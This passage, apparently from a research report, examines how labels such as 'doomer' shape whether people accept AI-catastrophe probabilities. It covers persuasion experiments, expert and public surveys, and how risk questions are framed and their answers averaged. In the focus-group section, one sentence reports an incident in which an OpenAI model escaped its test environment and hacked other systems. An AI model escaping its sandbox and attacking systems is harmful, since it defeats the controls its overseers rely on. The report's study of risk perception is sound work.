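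The 128 scientists the researchers surveyed predicted a larger penalty than the experiment found. Many said they hesitated to share political views online. If AI researchers similarly overestimate the penalty for being called a doomer, some may keep quiet or give a lower p(doom) than they believe, in which case the label would change the estimate before anyone hears it.

### A chatbot described as biased

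*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) measured how far people changed their minds. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT over three rounds. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

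Before the conversation, one group received no information and another read a general warning that AI systems may be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's views. The last group read this too, and also read how Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had supported the other party or criticised their own, and saw a photograph of him with one of the other party's leading politicians.

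| Warning | Average fall in agreement with the belief, on a 0–4 scale | Loss of persuasion (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Biased towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9–35%) |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% (16–40%) |

The general warning that ChatGPT might be biased had no detectable effect on people's responses, so what mattered was the suggestion that it was biased against their side. Complete reversals of opinion were also less common among people who read about Altman (22%) than among those who received no warning (34%).

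Even with the strongest warning, most of the persuasive effect remained. A 28% loss can be illustrated with the invented reader whose p(doom) rose from 2% to 8% on hearing a computer scientist say 20%. If the word "doomer" cut the weight given to the scientist's estimate by 28%, the reader's p(doom) would rise to 6.3% instead, still more than three times where it started.

People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. DiGiuseppe and Robison think motivated reasoning best fits this as an explanation for why the warnings worked, but people who suspect a source is biased also have an honest reason to challenge what it tells them. The researchers found no significant difference in the warnings' effect between strong and weak partisans, or between people who disliked the other party more and less. If people were mainly defending their party, one would expect the most committed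 to resist the most.

The arguments differed across the groups because ChatGPT responded to what each person wrote. Participants who argued more may have both had less persuasive conversations and trusted them less. An estimate printed in a newspaper doesn't have this problem, since everyone reads the same words.

### Evidence that cues matter less

Other experiments suggest that loyalty to a group doesn't stop people from responding to arguments. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) report in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* on a large survey experiment that tested 48 messages on American partisans. The messages gave arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position.

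The leader's position influenced people's attitudes, often more than the message did, but it didn't make the message less effective. Rand explains in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* that people treated the position and the message as separate pieces of evidence and combined them.

Suppose an argument raises support for a policy by 5 points, and learning that one's leader opposes the policy lowers it by 8. If the two effects add, support will fall by 3 points among people who encounter both. If the leader's position makes them ignore the argument, support will fall by 8. Tappin and colleagues' results fit the first pattern. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the study in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found that the results held up under several further checks.

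This doesn't contradict the chatbot experiment, which tested something different. Tappin and colleagues told people what their own leader thought about an issue. In the chatbot experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people that the source of the arguments was biased against their party. Labeling a speaker as a member of a camp is closer to that warning. A reader who likes accelerationists might be as open as anyone to an argument for AI risk after learning that Marc Andreessen rejects it, but less open after learning that the argument comes from a doomer.

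In the 2022 book *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock found across many survey experiments that people from different political groups tend to change their minds in the same direction and by similar amounts when they see the same information. They may still disagree as much afterwards, because they started with different views. This suggests that it is probably unusual for a reader to become less worried after hearing "20%" from a doomer. But most of these experiments didn't vary the source of the information, so they can't show how much difference the source makes.

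In two large experiments, Tappin and McKay found that giving people information about a policy reduced the influence of party cues, while getting them to think harder did not. Party cues may also be weak outside the laboratory. In *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, Skytte (2025) found that most people barely changed their policy views in response to signals about party positions in real news coverage.

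These experiments are more reassuring about arguments than about bare probabilities. A reader can examine an argument about how humans might lose control of AI without knowing who wrote it. A reader told only that "there is a 20% chance of catastrophe" has nothing to examine except the speaker, so a label can have more influence on whether they accept the estimate. Tappin and McKay's result suggests that giving reasons along with the number could reduce this influence. The reasons might not help readers decode the estimate, though, if they still have to guess which outcomes the speaker counts as a catastrophe.

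### Changing the messenger or the message about AI

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, came closer to this report's subject by varying the source credited for a claim about AI. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of four short texts or nothing. Two texts described how AI could reduce energy use in buildings, and two described how AI's electricity use could rival that of whole countries. In each pair, one text credited scientific research and the other a news article.

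Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment on a scale from −100 to 100. Those who had read nothing averaged 8.5, and the table shows how much each text changed that average.

| Claim | Credited to scientists | Credited to a news article |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The claim had a large effect, while its source had almost no effect. The source made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes measured, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and that single result could easily be chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment on heating choices in which the framing of the message made a difference but the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness did not.

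Participants also rated what the text claimed, on the same scale of −100 to 100. These ratings are a rough measure of decoding, and they averaged above 70 for both positive texts and below −70 for both negative ones. So readers understood the claims under either source, but their own views moved only part of the way towards them. For the positive texts, views moved about 20 points from a starting average of 8.5, which gives a weight of at most one third. Few experiments on speakers allow this calculation, because few measure both what readers believe and what they think the text claims.

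Speakers may still matter when the subject is AI. The two sources differed only mildly, since the news articles were themselves reporting research. Neither source belonged to a camp, and many people may see no reason for a scientist and a journalist to have opposite biases about AI's electricity use. In Alabrese and colleagues' experiment, political affiliation affected credibility more than seniority, university, gender or academic field did, so a person's occupation may be a weaker cue than their side.

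Tests of messages about existential risk leave out the speaker's camp. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people act, for instance by signing a petition. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

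This is weak evidence about whether people believe estimates of catastrophe. Somebody could accept a 20% chance of extinction and still find unemployment a better reason to contact a politician. The method also only ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked theme might still persuade many people. But the result suggests that when people respond poorly to a doomer's warning, they may be responding to the subject of extinction and not to the label. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to attribute the same warning to a speaker without the label.

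*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after hearing somebody from the most pessimistic camp in person, at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then had a conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments.

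Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the topic, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two gave a lower answer and none gave a higher one.

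So a speaker whom many would call a doomer could still persuade at least this audience. But people who choose to attend such a talk are unlikely to be hostile to the speaker, and their estimates were high before it began. About half of the roughly 180 attendees aren't in the comparison. There was also no control group, so some people may have raised their answers because they thought the organisers wanted them to. Even without these problems, the survey couldn't isolate the label's effect, because everyone heard the same speaker.

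Focus groups in the summer of 2026 provided weak evidence that reactions to a speaker on AI risk depend on the listener's politics. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first round of groups heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The message was much more persuasive in the second round, when the firm replaced the executives with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others.

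The firm changed both the source and the content between rounds, so the improvement might have nothing to do with the executives. An actual incident is better evidence than a warning, no matter who gives it. The difference between liberals and conservatives in the first round is more interesting, but it could reflect prior beliefs about AI as easily as distrust of the executives.

### The experiment that is missing

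It wouldn't be technically difficult to attach "doomer", "effective altruist" or a similar label to an estimate of AI catastrophe at random, though nobody seems to have published an experiment that does so. In its simplest form, worried and unworried readers would each see the same estimate from the same computer scientist, whom the text either calls a doomer or doesn't. That makes four groups, or cells. Each participant would go through four steps:

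1. Some weeks beforehand, they say how worried they are about AI and give their own probability of a defined catastrophe.
2. They read the scientist's estimate, with or without the label.
3. They say what probability they think the scientist meant, with a lowest and highest value, and which outcomes it covers.
4. They give their own probability of the same defined catastrophe again.

Step 3 measures decoding, and the change between steps 1 and 4 measures acceptance. Asking about the speaker's meaning may make people think harder about the label, so a random half of the participants should skip step 3. The experimenter could then compare the two halves' final answers to check whether the question affected them.

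Some participants should read a number attached to a precise event, such as "a 20% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100", and others a vaguer phrase such as "a serious chance of doom", which leaves the group label more room to affect how they interpret it. It would also help to ask participants separately what they think the scientist privately believes, in case they suspect that the stated estimate isn't sincere.

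If participants interpret the labelled and unlabelled scientist differently, the label could be distorting their interpretation or making it more accurate. Suppose they take "a serious chance" to mean 40% from a doomer and 20% from an unlabelled scientist. If people known as doomers use the phrase to mean 40%, the label has helped. The experimenter would therefore need to ask real speakers from each camp what they mean by the same phrases, and compare participants' guesses with their answers. The experimenter could then pay participants for accurate guesses, which should reduce the difference if they had been interpreting the phrase to suit themselves.

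The main practical obstacle is the number of participants. The most informative result would be an interaction, meaning that the label has a different effect on worried and unworried readers. For an interaction of *d* standard deviations, the number of people needed in each cell is approximately

*n* = 4 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / *d*)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The 4 reflects that the interaction combines the averages of four cells, each with its own sampling error. With *d* at 0.2, the formula gives about 785 people per cell, or 3,140 in total. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that detecting a difference of the same size between two groups takes 394 people in each. Testing a phrase as well as a number, each with its own four cells, would double the total to about 6,300.

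Even that may be too few people. The reader in the earlier example starts at 2% and ends at 8% without the label, or 6.3% if the label reduces the weight by 28%. If the label has this effect on unworried readers and none on worried ones, the interaction is about 1.7 percentage points. If people's final probabilities have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, that is only 0.07 standard deviations, and the experiment would need nearly 7,000 people per cell.

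Adjusting for people's initial beliefs would reduce the required sample to 1 − *r*² of its original size, where *r* is the correlation between their initial and final answers. With a correlation of 0.8, an experiment would need about 2,500 people per cell instead of 7,000.

Studying decoding takes fewer participants because each person can interpret many statements, which is partly why Gotzner needed only about 120. An experimenter could show each reader dozens of phrases, from "a remote possibility" to "almost certain", and attribute them at random to speakers from different camps. Repeated testing works less well for acceptance, because a reader who changes their mind after the first estimate brings the new belief to the second.

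## Whether published AI catastrophe probabilities can be compared

An experimenter can show every reader an estimate of the same defined event. In public debate, a speaker who says 10% and another who says 2% may be answering different questions, in which case one person could honestly hold both estimates. People who see the two numbers, often with a camp label attached, may still conclude that one camp thinks AI is five times as dangerous as the other does.

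### One panel and its many probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, regularly surveys the same group of AI experts for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy. The institute also surveys superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and members of the American public.

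LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, covered major risks. The table shows the experts' median answers, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Event | By the end of | Assumed AI progress to 2030 | Median expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | None stated | 62% |
| A catastrophe from any cause kills over 10% of people | 2100 | Rapid | 15% |
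| An AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | Rapid | 10% |
| The same | 2050 | Rapid | 5% |
| The same | 2030 | Rapid | 1% |
| The same | 2100 | Slow | 2% |
| The same | 2050 | Slow | 1% |
| The same | 2030 | Slow | 0.08% |

An article could report any of these numbers except the 15% as "experts' risk of AI catastrophe". The highest is 775 times the lowest, although the same panel gave both in the same few weeks.

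### Which catastrophe

An event that kills 50 people is about as deadly as a small airliner crash. LEAP's forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Someone could be nearly certain that such an event will happen and still think human extinction is impossible.

The choice of outcome can change which group looks more worried. The median superforecaster put the 50-death event at 70%, higher than the experts did. In a tournament that the institute ran in 2022, the experts gave the higher estimates for worse outcomes. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 12% and of AI-caused extinction at 3%, while the median superforecaster put them at 2.1% and 0.38%. The experts'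 figure for extinction was a quarter of their figure for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was less than a fifth.

"Catastrophe" in that tournament meant that more than 10% of people die within five years, and LEAP uses the same threshold. This definition overlaps with existential catastrophe, but neither category contains the other. A war that killed a billion people would pass the 10% threshold, but it wouldn't be existential if the survivors could rebuild. AI systems could also cause an existential catastrophe by taking permanent control of the world while killing hardly anyone. A reader who knows someone's probability for one of these events therefore can't tell whether their probability for the other is higher or lower.

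What counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what humanity's full potential includes. A forecaster might assign a 5% probability to extinction, 15% to survival under oppressive AI rule, and 70% to people living comfortably on Earth while AI systems keep the rest of the universe for themselves. Most people would probably say that this forecaster's p(doom) is 20%. But if humanity's potential includes settling other galaxies, the same forecaster's probability of existential catastrophe is 90%.

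While preparing a 2023 study of people who disagreed about AI risk, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute first wanted a definition of existential catastrophe close to that of the philosopher Toby Ord, who includes unrecoverable dystopias and other ways of destroying humanity's long-term potential. They couldn't find a satisfactory test for whether such a catastrophe had happened, so they settled for extinction and unrecoverable collapse. Questions that forecasters can answer precisely may therefore leave out some of what people mean by "doom".

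News reports sometimes present estimates of different outcomes side by side. In a study from late 2025, experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers this study and adds that an earlier tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. The 3% concerns a far worse outcome over a much longer period, but a reader could easily take it as a lower estimate of the same danger. It also came only from the tournament's experts, and the superforecasters' figure was about an eighth of that.

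### By when

The LEAP experts' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 10 times as high as their estimate for 2030 if progress is rapid, and 25 times as high if it is slow. The institute describes the risk under rapid progress as roughly five times the risk under slow progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than 12.

One way to convert between deadlines is to assume that the risk is the same every year. A probability *p* over *T* years then becomes

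1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*T*)

over *t* years. The experts' 10% by 2100, converted this way from the middle of 2026, would give 3.4% by 2050 and 0.6% by 2030. Their actual answers were 5% and 1%, so they seem to expect a disproportionate share of the danger to come early if AI advances quickly. A reader who assumed a steady risk would underestimate how worried they are about the next few decades.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger gave 10% as a lower bound on the chance of extinction within a decade, which is not equivalent to the LEAP experts' 10%. At a steady rate, a 10% risk per decade compounds to about 54% by the end of the century. Hubinger may not expect a steady rate, since many people who worry about AI think most of the danger will come around the time it overtakes humans. Still, a newspaper that printed the two figures together would make a large disagreement look like a consensus.

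### Caused by what, and on what condition

LEAP asked separately about catastrophes from any cause and those that AI directly causes. If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two thirds of the total risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% if progress is slow. Some forecasters said AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others considered dangers such as war to be substantial risks apart from AI.

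Part of this disagreement may come from how forecasters classify catastrophes rather than from what they expect to happen. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 3% chance of an AI system causing a catastrophe on its own initiative, and a further 4% chance of terrorists causing one with a virus they designed with AI's help. One forecaster attributes the second kind to the terrorists and reports an AI risk of 3%. The other attributes it to AI and reports 7%.

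Many published figures also depend on an assumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* distinguishes p(doom), the probability of extinction this century, from p(doom|TAI), the probability of extinction if transformative AI arrives that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Someone who doubts that such AI will arrive can still give a high figure for p(doom|TAI). The audience at Nate Soares's Harvard talk gave an average estimate above 50%, but had to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded.

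"Rapid progress" in LEAP is also a demanding condition. In Murphy and colleagues' scenario, AI systems by the end of 2030 can write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and shorten years of research to months or less, and household robots can do the dishes and fix the plumbing. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, but people still make almost all the scientific breakthroughs.

A forecaster who gives probabilities for both scenarios can combine them by weighting each by how likely the scenario is. Suppose someone puts catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and thinks there is a 30% chance that progress is rapid. Their overall probability is

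(0.30 × 10%) + (0.70 × 2%) = 3% + 1.4% = 4.4%

This forecaster could truthfully tell one journalist 10%, another 4.4% and a third 2%. The calculation includes only rapid and slow progress, but LEAP's original scenarios also include moderate progress. If the forecaster gave moderate progress a 40% chance, slow progress 30%, and catastrophe under moderate progress 5%, the overall probability of catastrophe would rise from 4.4% to 5.6%.

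It would be a mistake to do the same with a panel's medians, because the median answers to different questions can come from different people. Here are three imaginary forecasters whose medians match the numbers in the example:

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Catastrophe if rapid | Catastrophe if slow | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 2% | 16.4% |
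| C | 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 30% | 10% | 2% | 10% |

The median overall probability is 10%, more than twice the 4.4% from combining the other medians. It could also be lower than 4.4%. If A had answered 10% and 2% in the two catastrophe columns, B 2% and 0.1%, and C 50% and 10%, the column medians would be the same, but the median overall probability would be 2.8%. To find a panel's typical overall estimate, researchers have to combine each person's answers before taking the median. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it worked out AI's share of the total risk.

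Nor does the difference between 10% and 2% measure how much danger it would add to speed AI up. Worlds with rapid progress may differ in other ways, for example by having weaker regulation. (Forecasters on both sides did give a causal reason, which is that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.)

### A vote share reported as a probability

To calculate an overall risk from LEAP's conditional forecasts, we need to know how likely the panel thinks rapid progress is. The first LEAP report seemed to give that probability. In the version the institute released on 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario.

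According to the survey's appendix, respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Two users of the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that this is a forecast of a vote share. It should not be reported as the probability of the scenario. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, for example, might put the candidate's chance of winning at 90%.

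To see how much this could matter, take a respondent who really does think there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The respondent expects 85% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The average share to expect is then

(0.23 × 85%) + (0.77 × 20%) = 35%

The respondent should answer 35% if the scoring rule penalises squared errors, as LEAP's did. Under a rule that penalises the absolute size of the error, the best answer would be 20%, because the respondent expects that share in most cases. The same beliefs can therefore produce an answer of 23%, 35% or 20%, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

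The institute accepted the criticism and corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". But it is still unclear what respondents had in mind. The scenario descriptions ran to several pages, and one superforecaster later admitted to answering the simpler question of how likely rapid progress was. If many others did the same, the original wording may have been closer to what respondents meant, even though it misdescribed the question they were asked.

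The complicated question was sensible because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress has been rapid, and a vote gives researchers something to score forecasts against. The Forecasting Research Institute also pointed out that its main findings did not depend on this result, which came from one of 18 questions. The question in a later wave, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, was still about a vote, but its answer was a probability. It asked how likely it is that more than half of the panellists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists.

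Nobody in this episode had a group's position to defend, and the people who misread the number included those who wrote the question. People can make this kind of mistake without a group label, so when readers misinterpret a doomer, the label may not be the cause.

### The AI Impacts surveys of researchers

Before LEAP, the figures most often quoted as "what AI researchers think" came from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. It surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The largest wave with published results had 2,778 respondents in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The survey had three versions of a question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and each respondent received one at random.

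| What AI might do | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| Cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Cause it because humans can't control advanced AI | 10% | 19% |

The last of these events is a special case of the first, so a consistent person can't think it more likely. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the researchers as a group gave the narrower event the higher probability, perhaps because mentioning loss of control made it easier to picture how a disaster could happen. The medians probably exaggerate the difference. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

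Adding a deadline of 100 years also made little difference, although LEAP's experts gave very different answers for different dates. The LEAP experts gave forecasts for several dates and could see that later ones called for higher numbers. A researcher who sees only one version has nothing to compare it with. (Or the researchers may simply have thought that if AI is going to destroy humanity, it will do so within a century.)

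The main dispute about the 2023 survey concerned who answered it. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. If people who worry about AI are more likely to respond, the results will be too high, and a large sample does not correct this. Half of the respondents put the probability of catastrophe at 5% or more, so the survey shows only that at least about 7% of the invited researchers would do so.

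In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who led the surveys, argues that a large bias is unlikely. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few could have quit because they objected to the questions on extinction. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Most persuasively, the median answer among those who had thought about these impacts only a little or very little was also 5%.

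This last result is good evidence that committed AI safety researchers did not produce the 5%, but the researchers who ignored the invitation may still have been less worried for other reasons. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Here the camp label applied to the questions, and it kept at least one sceptic's answer out of the results. AI Impacts roughly estimated, from a tiny informal poll, that 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions.

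The surveys are now mainly of historical interest because AI has changed so much since 2023. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as coming soon.

### Percentages, odds, sliders and buttons

AI Impacts also addresses the more basic worry that people who rarely think in probabilities may say "5%" when something like 0.01% would better represent their view. The Forecasting Research Institute found an example among the public. In a survey that accompanied its 2022 tournament, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When people from the same sample later filled in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance", their median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

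Besides switching to odds, the researchers showed participants ten examples of probabilities before they answered, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes a US president. Anyone who thought extinction was less likely than a newborn becoming president would have had to choose a number above 10 million. The examples may therefore have affected the answers more than the switch to odds did. To separate the two effects, researchers could give some people percentages with the same rare examples, and others odds with familiar examples such as rolling a five on a die.

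Many of these people probably had no settled probability and constructed one from whatever the question offered, so there is little reason to treat either 2% or 1 in 30 million as what they really believed. It is also hard to say how a listener should interpret such an answer, since it doesn't report a belief the speaker held before being asked. Experts who have thought about AI risk for years should be less sensitive to the question's format. But even an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would turn an expert's 3% into about 0.005%, so it would be useful to ask experts in both formats.

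Smaller changes in format also seem to matter. In an informal poll of about 570 Americans, Grace and a colleague at AI Impacts asked for the probability that very advanced AI leads to humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment. Participants typed a number, moved a slider or chose a button with a range on it. The overall median was 11% and the mean 24%, but those who chose from buttons gave substantially lower answers. The buttons included "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which may have reminded people that very low answers were possible and acceptable.

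The participants then read an argument that AI might threaten humanity and answered again. In the main round, 65% gave the same answer as before, 20% gave a higher one and 15% a lower one, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Answers changed more often in both directions when people used a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. A researcher who used sliders to study how a group label affects people's acceptance of an estimate could mistake some of this noise for persuasion.

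The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates. It suggested that experts put the risk at around 5%, but most people who had typed a number or used a slider had started higher, so moving towards the experts meant becoming less worried. Campaigners who quote the 5% to alarm the public may sometimes reassure people instead, especially if people's own estimates are high only because of the response format.

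### Medians, means and geometric means

Even when everyone in a group answers the same question in the same format, the group's estimate depends on how the answers are summarized. In the AI Impacts survey, the means were well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. "AI researchers put the risk at 5%" and "AI researchers put the risk at 16%" could both describe the same data, with the first reporting the median and the second the mean.

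A third option is the geometric mean of the odds. An analyst converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds of all *n* people together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability. Here is what the three methods give for five imaginary forecasters who say 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%, and what happens if the most optimistic one says 0.0001% instead:

| Summary | Lowest answer 0.1% | Lowest answer 0.0001% |
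|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 23% | 23% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6% | 1.6% |

The mean barely changes whether a sceptic answers one in a thousand or one in a million, but it is very sensitive to an answer of 90%. The geometric mean is sensitive to both very low and very high answers. It also becomes zero if anyone answers 0%, so analysts usually drop the zeros, which removes the most optimistic people from the group. On four extinction questions in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave 25 of the 31 zeros.

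The choice of mean can determine the headline figure. One entrant in a prize competition on AI risk asked 42 people about each step on the way to an AI catastrophe, then simulated thousands of combinations of their answers. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%, while the ordinary mean was roughly in line with the 15% that the competition's sponsor had proposed. The ordinary mean is the overall chance of catastrophe if each combination is equally likely to be right, while the geometric mean better describes a typical combination. A reader who sees only "1.6%" can't tell which of these the writer meant to report.

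LEAP mostly reports medians but uses means for the three scenarios of AI progress, because each person's answers add up to 100% and means preserve that total, while medians may not. For example, if three people each give 60% to a different scenario and 20% to each of the other two, the median for every scenario is 20%, and the medians add up to 60%.

### What a stated definition would fix

A speaker can arguably clear up most of these problems in one sentence. For example, they could say, "I think there is about a 4% chance that, at some point before 2100, AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years." This specifies the outcome and the deadline, and the estimate clearly doesn't depend on a particular pace of progress. The reader no longer has to guess from a label such as "doomer" whether the speaker counts disempowerment.

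But "directly causes" would still not settle whether the case of the terrorists counts. A definition also can't show whether the speaker would have given a much lower number if asked for odds. Speakers can check this by converting 4% to 1 in 25 and asking whether they still stand by it. When the figure describes a group, the reader also needs to know who declined to answer and which kind of average the researchers used.

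Definitions also tend to get lost when other people repeat an estimate. LEAP's 10% comes with an outcome, a deadline, a cause and a condition, and a headline has room for perhaps one of them. Speakers can do little about this except choose the figure that would mislead least on its own, which for most audiences is probably the overall estimate. People who hear "10%" are unlikely to realize that it applies only if progress is rapid.

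Even two people who use the same full definition can give different estimates for reasons that aren't visible in a single number. The forecaster with the 4.4% estimate gave rapid progress a 30% chance. Somebody who agreed about the danger in each scenario but gave rapid progress a 90% chance would say 9.2%. They disagree only about how fast AI will advance. An interviewer could discover this by asking each of them for the probability of catastrophe with and without rapid progress, as well as the total.

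## Whether the camps hold different probabilities

A listener could learn from a label such as "doomer" what probability the speaker is likely to give and how far to trust it. Researchers have looked for both by asking the same questions of groups with different views or backgrounds. Nobody seems to have recruited people as doomers or accelerationists, so the groups in these studies are stand-ins for the camps.

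### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Over four stages, they forecast alone, argued in teams and revised their answers, with payments for accuracy and persuasive explanations. Among other things, they estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

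| AI-caused extinction by | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The experts were more worried at every date, but the size of the gap depends on how one measures it. Between 2030 and 2100, the ratio between the two groups' estimates falls from 200 to 8, while the difference grows from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points.

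The medians also do not show most of the disagreement. For 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, not counting answers of zero. The AI experts' estimates varied less but, apart from two outliers, still ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

To see how this limits what a label can tell a listener, suppose each group's estimates form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten. (That figure is invented.) The medians for 2100 are 0.9 powers of ten apart. The chance that a randomly chosen superforecaster gives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen expert is then

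Φ(−0.9 / (1.5 × √2)) ≈ 34%

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Somebody who always bet that the expert was the more worried of the two would lose about a third of the time.

The "expert" group was also mixed. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out two differences that complicate the comparison. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The expert median is too high if unworried experts were more likely to drop out, but there is no direct evidence that they were.

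Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants were methodical Bayesians, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when a forecast is too distant for the outcome to embarrass them. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

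The extreme long-range forecasts don't prove much, because someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s could also make unremarkable forecasts for 2024. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to explain this way, and is what one would expect of people who mostly discuss AI with others who agree with them.

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. Those who did this well tended to give lower estimates of every risk. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small circle who often discuss forecasts together, so they may have scored higher because they know how their colleagues think, not because their risk estimates are better.

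### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI. Three of the outcomes were scores on standard tests of language models.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
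|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
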